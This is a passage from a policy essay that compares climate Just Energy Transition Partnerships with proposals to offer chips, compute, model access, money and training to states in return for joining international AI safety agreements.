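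The size and form of the likely offer also made a deal less attractive to India. Sandeep Pai, an energy analyst, told Climate Home News that India could raise sums like those offered to South Africa and Indonesia by itself on commercial markets. By one estimate, India needs $900 billion over 30 years to meet its renewable energy targets, an average of $30 billion a year. An offer like Indonesia's, $20 billion over five years, would have covered about 13% of what India needed over that period.

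Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, argued in an editorial that a deal should focus on the coal-dependent power sector rather than renewable energy, the reverse of the government's priorities. It said renewable energy companies could already raise private money and were held back mainly by storage, grid design and regulation, while the power sector had repeatedly needed public bailouts. The argument is persuasive on where outside money would have added most, but it does not address the government's worry about meeting rising demand.

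At the UN climate conference in Baku in November 2024, Flasbarth confirmed to Clean Energy Wire that the two sides had agreed to end the talks. He blamed "some kind of suspicion" in India about whether it would remain "in the driver's seat". Jain and Bustami write that the negotiations failed at that conference, but analysts had expected since at least 2023 that there would be no deal.

Indian ministers' statements suggest that India did not sign mainly because of concerns about coal and control over national policy. The evidence that India feared more debt comes mostly from analysts, though it is consistent with Indian officials' criticism of South Africa's loans. A partnership without coal closures was possible in principle, since Senegal signed one. Germany and India instead chose to cooperate on renewables outside a JETP, including through an investors' conference.

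### The commitment problem

Even when both sides want a deal, each has to rely on the other's promise, because none of the declarations is binding and neither side can go to court over a broken pledge.

A host can take the money and later reverse what it was paid to do. Eskom mothballed all of Komati's units in 1990 and later brought them back into service, so a closed coal station can reopen unless someone dismantles it. A host can also close one plant and allow another to open elsewhere. More often, hosts have changed their minds before closing anything, as with Eskom's delayed closures and Cirebon-1. In both cases, the lenders had paid out little of the closure money, so they lost little.

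The partners can break their side of the deal by ending payments after the host has acted. The host cannot easily undo what it has done, because a new electricity law is hard to repeal once private companies have invested under it, and miners who have lost their jobs do not get them back if a foreign parliament cuts its aid budget. The US withdrawal showed that a new government can cancel a pledge within weeks. A signed loan is safer for the host than a pledge because it is a contract.

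Having many partners offers some protection. After the United States left, Flasbarth said that sharing responsibility among so many was "turning out to be very helpful" (BMZ, 2025). If a host has a single partner with an 80% chance of continuing to pay, it has a 20% chance of losing everything. With ten equal partners, each with the same chance and deciding independently, the host would still receive 80% of the money on average, but it would be almost certain to receive some. However, each partner also adds its own rules.

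### Payment in advance, in stages or on results

The timing of payment determines which side takes the risk. Payment in advance suits a host that must build a solar plant before it can close a coal plant, but it leaves the partners with little influence if the host then keeps the coal plant open. A loan gives them slightly more protection than a grant, especially if they can raise the interest rate when the host misses a deadline, as Meridian proposed for South Africa.

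Payment on results shifts the risk to the host. The partners pay only after an independent body confirms that the plant has closed, and the host has to fund the work until then. For a country that borrows at 10%, a promise of $100 million in five years is worth about $62 million today. The partners would have to promise $161 million to cover $100 million of spending now, and more if the host doubted that they would pay.

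When payment is made in stages, each side risks only part of the total. If the partners split $1 billion into ten payments, and the host does a tenth of the work for each, neither side can lose much more than $100 million at any stage. This works well for power lines or repairs to city networks, but less well for a coal station, which is either open or closed, or for a law that parliament passes in a single vote. The last payment is also a weak point, because a side that already has what it wanted has less reason to finish.

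Jain and Bustami propose a compromise between payment in stages and payment for results. The host would issue green bonds, which raise money only for environmental projects and require outside verification, and the partners would pay part of the interest. Cutting the host's interest rate by one or two percentage points on a $1 billion bond would save it $10 million to $20 million a year. The host would get its capital at the start, while the partners would pay gradually and could check how the capital was used. But if the partners stopped paying, the host would still owe the bondholders full interest.

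### Whether an offer is worth accepting

A host deciding whether to join has to compare its costs with what it can expect to receive, which may be far less than the amount announced. For example, the partners might announce $10 billion, while the host would bear $1 billion in costs, such as compensating a coal plant's owners and supporting its workers.

- If 30% of the headline arrives, the host receives $3 billion.
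- If the grant element of that money is 30%, the gift is worth $0.9 billion. The rest is borrowing the host must pay for.
- If there is an 80% chance that the partners keep paying, the expected gift is $0.72 billion.

The host would lose $280 million on average, so it refuses. It would refuse even if it fully trusted the partners, because a certain gift of $0.9 billion is still less than the cost. The partners could make the offer worthwhile by delivering at least 42% of the headline amount or by raising the grant element to 42%.

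These numbers are invented, but Indian policymakers have raised a similar objection. Gillispie, in *The Struggle for (Cleaner) Power*, reports that they worry the partnerships leave the underlying cost of giving up coal unchanged, partly because the host must repay the loans. A country with good access to credit also gains less from a cheap loan. If the host in the example could borrow at 4%, the grant element of a ten-year loan at 2% would be only 16%, and the expected gift would fall to $0.38 billion.

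The sum omits several benefits. The grant element measures the interest a host saves, but not the value of capital it could not otherwise have borrowed. A partnership might also reassure private investors and lower the cost of other loans. Foreign experts can help write market rules or design a grid. Cleaner air and fewer power cuts also have value, even if no partner pays for them. A government that already wants the reforms should count only the extra cost of doing them sooner.

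It also omits some drawbacks, including the demands on officials' time, the risk of a falling currency and the political damage from appearing to take orders from abroad.

The example also assumes that the host will keep its promise, but South Africa's overall offer kept growing after Eskom delayed its closures. If a government sees an even chance of postponing the expensive closures without losing the money, its expected cost falls to $0.5 billion. That is less than the expected gift of $0.72 billion, so it has a reason to sign. The partners would then have an even chance of getting the closures they were paying for.

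## What AI benefits have been offered or proposed to states behind the leaders

Only a few countries have companies that can build the most advanced AI systems. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, these were mainly the United States and China in January 2025, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates trying to catch up. An agreement to limit the risks of AI would first need the leading states to join. Several proposals would also offer other states computing power, access to models, money or training in return for joining.

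### Why a coalition might need states behind the leaders

A company can train an AI model on chips in another country. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Chinese laboratories had used advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. If the countries that host such data centres stayed outside a safety agreement, developers could train models there that members had banned, and inspectors would have no right to check. The Gulf states are the most important of these hosts. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, advised the US government to keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but under safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

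Controls on chip exports also depend on other governments. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. These allies can stop a sale at the source, but if a buyer later resells a chip through a third country, only that country's customs officers can easily intercept it. Mining countries have some influence too, since chips and data centres need materials such as gallium and copper.

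The last reason is that a country could become a refuge for developers avoiding the rules. O'Keefe warned that governments may loosen their laws to attract capital and talent. Dennis and colleagues add that a state with a small AI industry may refuse to join an agreement if it expects the rules to hold that industry back. If a developer in such a state built a dangerous system, it could harm countries that had kept to the agreement.

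These reasons apply to some countries far more than others. A state with cheap electricity, a busy port or an important mine has something to trade. Many poor countries have few data centres and no chip industry, so a coalition interested only in reducing risk would gain little from paying them now. It might gain more later, if advanced models become cheap enough to train almost anywhere.

The case for including the poorest countries therefore rests more on fairness and legitimacy. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count showing that 118 countries took part in none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. They also separate three motives for sharing AI benefits: helping poor countries grow, letting them control their own technology, and winning their cooperation. A programme designed for growth would give most to the poorest states, while one designed to win cooperation would give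 most to the states that could do the most harm by staying out.

### What leading states could share

| Benefit | How a state would receive it | How the giver could stop it | What the recipient would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Purchase at a subsidised price, or as a gift | Refuse new chips and technical support | The chips, until they wear out or become outdated |
| Cloud computing | Credits to use chips in someone else's data centre | Close the account | Any models and results it had already copied out |
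| Access to a model | A subscription, or a connection to the developer's servers | Block the user or the country | Work already done with the model |
| Downloadable model | Free download of the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned | Withhold newer versions | The model |
| Money | Aid, a global fund or a share of company profits | Stop paying | Whatever it had already received |
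| Training | Courses, research posts and university partnerships | Stop funding new places | The skills, if the people stay |

A coalition that wants to enforce safety rules would prefer benefits it can withdraw. Suppose it promises a country $100 million of computing power over five years, and the country leaves after one. If the coalition provides $20 million of cloud credits a year, it can withhold the remaining $80 million. If it delivers all the chips at the start, the country can keep using them for the other four years and train whatever it likes. O'Keefe warned that a recipient could "defect from the agreement but still walk away with shared assets". He thought the success of Chips for Peace might depend on finding ways to help recipients that would also hold up if one defected.

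The recipient has the opposite worry, that the benefit could be withdrawn. A hospital system or tax office that runs on a foreign model would struggle if it lost access. Dennis and colleagues argue that a sudden withdrawal could leave a country more vulnerable than if it had never received the benefit. A leading state could also threaten withdrawal to demand concessions unrelated to safety, or restrict trade in a technology and then offer to lift the restriction as a benefit.

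The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly a government can cut off access to AI. Days after Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to them over security risks. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The suspension covered all foreign nationals, including those of close allies such as Canada, where Rieger (2026), in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, described shock across the technology industry. The department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but foreign users had no say in the decision.

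Technical controls might let a coalition share hardware with less risk. Cloud companies could classify what their customers are computing and flag large training runs. Chip designers could build in controls that prevent certain uses, though Dennis and colleagues caution that these need much more research. Either method would give outsiders a view of how a country uses its computing power, and governments that want control over their own technology may object.

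Sharing technology could also make competition between states more dangerous. If a trailing state expects to lose a race to build advanced AI, it may decide not to compete. Better chips or models could narrow the gap enough that it decides to try. Money is safer in this respect because a state that expects a share of the profits has less to lose by staying out of the race, although it could still spend the money on chips.

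Money is also the most flexible benefit for the recipient, but perhaps the hardest to obtain. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI limited its investors' returns, with any excess going to its non-profit parent, but by the time of the Centre's report it was planning to abandon that structure. Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend the revenue on aid, but their record on aid is poor. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income.

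Access to a model may bring little benefit to people who lack reliable internet, can't afford a subscription, or speak a language the model handles poorly. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in sub-Saharan Africa only 37% were online in 2023. At January 2025 prices, a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT cost at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. Users can also bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some of these languages, so wider access could increase risk.

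Trained people can also leave the country. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 figure that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A training programme in a poor country may supply staff to companies in a rich one unless it also creates jobs at home.

### The nuclear bargain as a model

Many of the proposals borrow from the control of nuclear technology. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower offered to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting its dangers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew out of that speech. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they gained a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. The IAEA carries out the inspections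 and runs projects to help its members use nuclear technology.

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace applies this bargain to AI through three commitments:

- **Safety regulation:** Members would make sure that frontier AI systems in their territory meet common standards, aimed only at catastrophic risks. They would monitor large computing providers to enforce the standards.
- **Benefit-sharing:** States that gain most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for the others, especially members in the Global South.
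- **Non-proliferation:** Members would use export controls and cybersecurity rules to keep high-risk systems away from non-members.

Recipients could choose among subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wanted recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decided what the benefits should be. A German official later used the same phrase about India's worries over its energy partnership. An international body would set the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Experts from that body would inspect members, and members would assess one another. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models.

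This plan offers benefits to states that accept regulation, but much of their incentive comes from the threat of losing chips. It therefore combines a reward with the kind of penalty in Nordhaus's climate club. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies more on the penalty. It proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state could import advanced chips only if a new international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Joining would give the state permission to buy chips but no other benefit.

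*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a related plan by Trager and colleagues in which a state would need certification for its AI regulation and, to keep it, would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Each new member would make the agreement more attractive to the remaining states, which would have fewer countries to trade with. The rule would be costly for an early member whose main trading partners had not joined.

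The nuclear comparison has serious weaknesses. O'Keefe points out that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A country can have an ordinary economy without such uranium, but it might fall badly behind without AI chips. Withholding chips is therefore a stronger and less fair threat. The harmless uses also make inspection harder, since the same data centre can run a hospital's software one week and train a dangerous model the next, and even nuclear inspectors took decades to develop their methods.

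Developing countries also have reason to doubt the nuclear precedent. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South think the benefits of programmes like the IAEA's fell short of what was promised. Dennis and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty created a lasting inequality between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, and that this inequality has become more contentious. An AI agreement in which two countries keep the strongest models and the rest accept inspections would invite the same complaint.

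*America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet interests competed to sell nuclear power to developing countries while their governments signed arms control agreements with each other. This suggests that competing offers of AI need not prevent the leading states from agreeing on limits.

### Plans that share a joint project or a windfall

Under some proposals, states would create the benefits jointly instead of receiving them from rich states. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based international project to develop safe, advanced AI and distribute the results equitably among participating states. Countries that would otherwise be bystanders could influence how the technology develops. Security checks on the project's researchers would limit how much most members learned about its methods.

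*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a more practical body, a Frontier AI Collaborative. It would use money from member states and development programmes to buy or develop AI systems for people commercial developers neglect, and would work with local businesses and governments to identify their needs. Its first aim would be to spread useful technology. The paper presents the possible gains for international stability as more speculative.

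*Sharing the AI Windfall* considers, from the standpoint of American interests, why the US government might share money or monitored access to unreleased models to obtain agreements that leave every signatory better off. Monitored access suits this purpose well because the provider can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a precedent for such trades in the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the benefits of plants and other genetic material. It notes that the protocol can be seen, crudely, as a payment for access to that material.

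Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with low-risk help, such as internet connections and narrow applications for health or farming, while governments discuss conditions for anything more ambitious. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, also look for ways to widen access while still considering safety. Starting small builds trust, but anyone hoping to trade benefits for safety commitments loses some leverage, because a country will not accept inspections to get an internet connection or farming application it already has.

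*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes benefits that spread through markets from those that someone shares deliberately. A coalition has little to offer where markets already work. By early 2025, for example, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded freely available language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. The most useful incentives for joining an agreement are things a country cannot get elsewhere, such as scarce chips or the newest closed models, but these are also what leading states are least willing to share.

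### China's new organisation

China has made the largest institutional offer so far. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Indonesia and South Africa, which both host energy partnerships, also signed.

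The agreement aims to narrow the gap in access to AI. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, providing training, and supporting open-source models. The agreement does not commit China to a sum of money. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, and the organisation can also accept money from companies, individuals and other bodies.

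The most definite promise came from President Xi Jinping at the conference the next day. He pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided these equally among the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, each would get seven or eight places a year.

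Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the researcher Veronika Blablová wrote that little was known about the organisation's funding or specific projects. She described it as mostly a container for "AI-related activities already happening bilaterally". This raises a question that donors also faced over the energy partnerships, which is whether the money is new. The agreement takes effect once three states ratify it, so the organisation could start work with very few members.

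States that join take on no particular safety duty. The agreement's purposes include addressing AI risks together and aligning members' rules, but Magliveras found that it sets no criteria for membership and is open to every state. It covers only civilian AI. Members could adopt safety standards later, by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. Blablová thinks this could do some good, because studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones.

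The organisation may matter less to its members than the Chinese models that anyone can already download. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also contributed to the CEIAS collection, argues that China wants these models to become the global default, even though giving them away leaves their developers with little profit. A government can use them without joining anything, and nobody can withdraw them once they are downloaded. O'Keefe foresaw in 2024 that his plan might have to compete with Chinese aid with fewer rules. A country that can get a nearly equivalent model for free has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for an American one.

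The American ban of June 2026 helped China's case. Blablová wrote that Washington's "confusing and rapidly changing policies" could make China seem the steadier partner. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and told the conference that every nation "needs a seat at the table", according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

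### American exports and the supply-chain coalition

Earlier American offers were small. In 2024 the State Department's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and wider access in developing countries. Dennis and colleagues report that the US Export-Import Bank authorised nearly $8 million of finance for foreign buyers of American AI technology between January 2020 and September 2023. Like Spain's export credits to South Africa, that finance could be used only to buy from the lending country's companies.

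The Trump administration has since put more emphasis on sales. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign customers. The government can support selected packages with loans and guarantees, but the order set no total for this support. Companies must follow US export controls, but buyers do not have to join an agreement on AI risk or test their models for dangerous capabilities.

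CNAS favoured exports of this kind, arguing that good applications would reduce other countries' demand for their own advanced computing and make the United States a more attractive partner. This could improve safety by keeping the most powerful chips in fewer places. But a government that wants technological independence might see the policy as an attempt to keep it as a customer.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals to chips and data centres. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reported that Israel and Qatar, which rarely cooperate, joined within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, and that India followed in February. The members include chip suppliers and hosts of data centres, which a safety coalition would also want. But they joined for investment and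 secure supplies, and Pax Silica's declaration does not require them to limit dangerous AI.

### The UN fund, the India summit and African finance

Governments at the UN have discussed a fund for AI in developing countries since 2024, when they asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, for options to finance it through voluntary contributions. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a fund of $3 billion, or about $22 million for each G77 member if divided equally. That figure is a target, which is an earlier stage than the pledges made in the energy partnerships. The fund would build basic skills, data and computing capacity, and countries would not have to accept limits on frontier AI to qualify.

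The United States, China and dozens of other countries endorsed the summit's declaration, which supported wider access to AI resources through a voluntary charter. Under the charter, each government decides what, if anything, to contribute. But India drew attention to the concerns of developing countries. Earlier summits in the series had spent less time on these concerns than on safety.

African institutions have a larger financial target. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026, hoping to "mobilise" $10 billion, the same verb that caused so much confusion in Indonesia and Vietnam. Eight months later, a UNDP delegation visited the bank to move the initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that work will begin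 in five countries. The initiative aims to raise productivity, not to bring countries into a safety agreement.

### Access to chips as a condition

Export controls provide the clearest conditions in practice. A Biden administration rule divided the world into three groups for access to advanced chips and model weights. Close allies faced almost no restrictions, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy the chips. Most countries fell into a middle group, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. A country that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to start again.

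A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies to data centres in other countries, so companies there may have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. The United States can therefore attach conditions to computing power abroad. This condition concerns who uses the chips, and a data centre can meet it without any check on whether the models it trains are safe.

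## What the partnerships do and do not teach about AI coalitions

*Governing the Unprecedented*, an essay by a specialist in climate governance, criticizes how little climate policy and AI governance have learned from each other. Writers who compare the two fields mostly discuss carbon markets or the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. They rarely discuss the energy partnerships, so the lessons below are inferences from the partnerships' record, not an established view.

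### Earlier comparisons between climate and AI

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes a permit system for computing power. A regulator would cap the amount available for high-stakes training runs, and developers would buy permits to use it. Developers with better safeguards would need fewer. For example, a run that uses 100 units might need 80 permits if independent evaluators rated it low-risk and 150 if high-risk. Revenue from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them. That money would not have to come from an aid budget, although a finance ministry might still want to keep it. Christoph accepts that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to escape the cap.

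*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health. A public good, such as a stable climate, is one that everyone can enjoy without leaving less for others. If AI safety is also a public good, a state can benefit from the safety that an agreement's members pay for without joining. A coalition can respond by offering outsiders something it can withhold. The energy partners offered loans, and an AI coalition could offer access to models.

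*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, available substitutes for the harmful chemicals, and economic arrangements that addressed who would bear the costs. The consensus may have mattered less than this suggests. According to *World Ozone Day*, published by the German development research institute IDOS, scientists in the 1980s had not settled whether some of the chemicals damaged the ozone layer. Governments still concluded the treaty within two years of the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole. So an AI agreement might not have to wait for scientists to agree about the risks.

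A bigger problem is that nobody can offer an AI developer a harmless substitute for a more capable model, whereas a factory can make refrigerators with a different coolant.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is probably the best precedent for paying states to join an agreement. It pays the agreed extra cost to developing countries of complying with the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory's new production line would cost $5 million with the old coolant and $7 million with a safer one, the Fund would cover the $2 million difference.

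| | Energy partnerships | Multilateral Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Non-binding declarations | A treaty with binding, dated targets for rich and poor countries |
| Form of the money | Mostly loans, with grants at 3–6% of public money | Mainly grants for agreed extra costs |
| Who allocates it | Each funder separately | One committee, on which donors and recipients have equal numbers |
| Cost of staying out | None beyond losing the offer | Trade restrictions |

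The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* emphasises that the Montreal Protocol gives developing countries more time to comply, but that their obligations are as binding and measurable as those of rich countries. The system has also worked for newer targets. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the treaty to HFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases used in cooling. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023.

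These results were fairly cheap. The Fund approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, an average of $1.9 million each. That total is less than the €200 million needed to compensate the owners of Senegal's one coal-fired power station. The Fund's success therefore does not show that a similar body could have paid for coal closures with a similar budget.

It also does not show that grants alone persuaded countries to join. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) credits the treaty's trade sanctions as well, because they made it costly to stay outside.

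Even under a treaty, donors do not always provide what an independent assessment recommends. Every three years, an expert panel estimates how much money the Fund needs, and the parties then decide how much to contribute. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount so far, according to IISD's *Ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. For 2027–2029 the panel estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the talks. The parties approved $695 million, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). That is 41% to 57% of the estimated need.

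### State the gift separately

South Africa and Vietnam show what can go wrong when partners announce a single large total. South African officials had expected mostly grants, and Vietnam signed without knowing how much of the public money would be commercial lending.

AI benefits are even easier to overstate, because many of them have no stable price. Suppose a coalition promises a country a fixed amount of model use for five years, worth $20 million a year at today's prices, and announces a gift of $100 million. Dennis and colleagues found that the price of using advanced models was falling rapidly. If the price halved every year, the country could have bought the same use for about $39 million. A promise of $20 million a year in credits would be fairer, because the country would get more use as prices fell.

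Sales should be counted the same way. If a government arranges for a country to buy chips worth $100 million at a 10% discount, the gift is $10 million. An export loan adds only its grant element.

Politicians have a reason to prefer announcing the large total. Grants to Indonesia of about $300 million would have made a poor headline at a G20 summit, and without the headline some leaders might not have offered anything. But they could have announced the grant figure alongside the total.

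### Promise only what governments control

In Indonesia and Vietnam, half of each headline sum was to come from private banks, and the governments had no way to make them lend.

This lesson applies even more strongly to AI, because private companies own most of the leading models. The banks in GFANZ could expect to earn something from a good solar farm, whereas AI companies would be giving away profits. Dennis and colleagues point out that this may conflict with a company's duty to its shareholders, and that developers may want to keep their money for larger training runs.

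A government can reduce this problem by buying the benefit before offering it. If the government has already signed a five-year contract with a cloud company, the recipient no longer depends on the company's goodwill. Governments can also offer money and university places, which they control more directly.

The opposite problem arose in June 2026, when the United States suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models that the company was willing to supply. An offer of model access therefore needs the continued consent of both the developer and its government, and neither should make it alone.

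### Make payments outlast a government

The United States cancelled its pledges to South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam two months after a new president took office. Other partners limited the damage, but they were not obliged to.

An AI coalition could protect recipients by collecting several years of funding at the start. If five states each put $200 million into a jointly run fund, it could release $200 million a year for five years, as long as the recipients kept their promises. An election in one donor country would not affect these payments until the money ran out. Parliaments may resist because they would lose control over money they had already approved. Recipients would still depend on donors to refill the fund, as they do with the Multilateral Fund, where donors decide every three years how much to add.

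Advance payment works less well for technology. No sensible government would promise never to restrict a model, because it might later learn that the model helps people build weapons. It could promise notice of a restriction where safety allows, and money for switching to another system. A hospital could keep an older, less dangerous model as a backup.

Very powerful AI could undermine even a well-designed promise. A state that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage over all the others might stop worrying about how they would respond if it broke its word.

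### Pay for the costly act itself

The partnerships had money for power lines and solar plants but struggled to pay for giving up coal. At Indonesia's Cirebon-1 coal plant, nobody had agreed to pay for the replacement electricity, and Senegal's grants would not have covered the cost of closing its only coal station.

Csanadi and Helmeci argue that each partnership's members must decide whether their highest priority is cutting emissions or expanding energy supply. Otherwise, lenders could report progress by funding a metro line or a hydropower plant while coal stations stayed open.

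In AI, the difficult step differs by country. A state with large data centres may have to turn away developers that refuse inspections. A state in the chip supply chain may lose sales. A state with neither mainly needs staff who can write rules and check compliance. Christoph's auction revenue would suit the last group but do much less for the others.

The payment also has to reach whoever bears the cost. Suppose a data-centre company loses $50 million a year by turning away such developers, and the coalition gives the country's health ministry medical AI worth as much. The country breaks even, but the company has a reason to lobby against the agreement. Indonesia's state power company, PLN, had a similar reason to resist coal closures, because most of the savings would have gone to others.

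Paying for restraint can also encourage threats. A government might plan a data centre for unregulated developers just so that a coalition would pay it to cancel the project. The coalition could refuse to pay for anything that did not exist before negotiations began, but this would reward countries that had already built data centres and give nothing to those that had held back. The lesson therefore applies more clearly to the cost of inspections, which a coalition can check, than to business a country says it could have had.

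### Who creates the risk

The partners want to cut emissions from the host country's own coal plants, and closing one helps a little, whatever other countries do. But most non-leading states have no frontier AI to restrain, so their joining an agreement would do little to reduce the risk directly. This weakens the case for paying all of them large sums. It also means that many would give up little by joining, so a small payment might be enough.

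*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, contrasts billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter". Having fewer actors might make AI the easier problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, however, describes AI development as involving more diverse actors than climate change. Both could be right at different times, because more groups will be able to build powerful models if the cost keeps falling.

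An AI coalition would be simpler to negotiate if only a few states mattered, but each of them could have more bargaining power. The world gets 90% of the benefit if nine of ten equal emitters cut their emissions to zero. But if only one of ten states with large data centres refuses inspections, a developer can take a dangerous project there. That state could ask for a great deal in return for joining.

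The same reasoning counts against a coalition that leaves out unfriendly states. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes this point against a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that democracies share chips and coordinate their rules. A biological weapon designed with an AI model's help would threaten people in every country, whether or not it belonged to the coalition.

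### How easily each side can stop

A power line stays in the host country after a partnership collapses, but a provider can end access to an AI model in a day. This makes AI benefits more useful for enforcing an agreement but less valuable to the recipient. A government that expects to lose access at some point will discount the benefit and may spend extra money keeping another system ready.

The recipient's promise is also easier to reverse in AI than in coal closures, because a state that loses access to models can send the inspectors home. Providing the benefits in stages would therefore work better in AI. The two sides could exchange a year of access for a year of inspections and then renew the deal.

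On balance, this difference makes an AI bargain easier to start but harder to rely on. The bargain would offer little protection if a single training run after the inspectors left could cause lasting damage.

### Benefits that add to the danger

Unlike solar panels, which do not make climate change worse, chips and advanced models can give more people the means to cause harm. This limits how freely a coalition can offer what recipients may want most. Adan and colleagues therefore make preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities one of three pillars of their framework, alongside technology transfer and the redistribution of economic gains.

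Blomquist and colleagues note that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, so governments may hesitate to share them. Money, narrow applications and closely monitored access are safer to offer, but less attractive to a state that wants its own AI industry.

A state that receives free medical AI could spend the savings on chips, so a coalition would still need to inspect recipients even if it gave them only safe AI. The closest parallel in the partnerships is Senegal, which could still build gas plants with the money it saved on solar.

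### Competing offers

China's new AI organisation offers training and technology without requiring any particular safety measures. This makes a safety coalition's offer worth less. Suppose a free Chinese model would bring a country benefits worth $80 million, and the coalition's newer model would bring $100 million. The coalition's offer is then worth only the extra $20 million. If the coalition's inspections would cost the country $30 million in staff time and lost business, the country would be better off refusing.

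Competition is good for recipients, which can choose the better offer or accept both, but it means the coalition must offer more in return for every safety condition. It also weakens penalties, because a state that loses access to American chips or models may be able to buy Chinese ones. The problem would be much smaller if the United States and China agreed on the same minimum safety terms and competed on everything else.

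AI's benefits also differ from those of coal in size and timing. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody expected fossil fuels to cure cancer. When the benefits are larger, restraint means giving up more, but a coalition also has more to offer. AI's rapid development makes benefits that take years to prepare less useful as offers. Vietnam waited 29 months for its first loan agreement, and an AI model promised that far ahead would probably be obsolete when it arrived.

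### Was the idea or the design at fault?

The offers persuaded South Africa, Indonesia, Vietnam and Senegal to join. The difficulties came afterwards, when the hosts had to take expensive steps and the partners had to provide the money.

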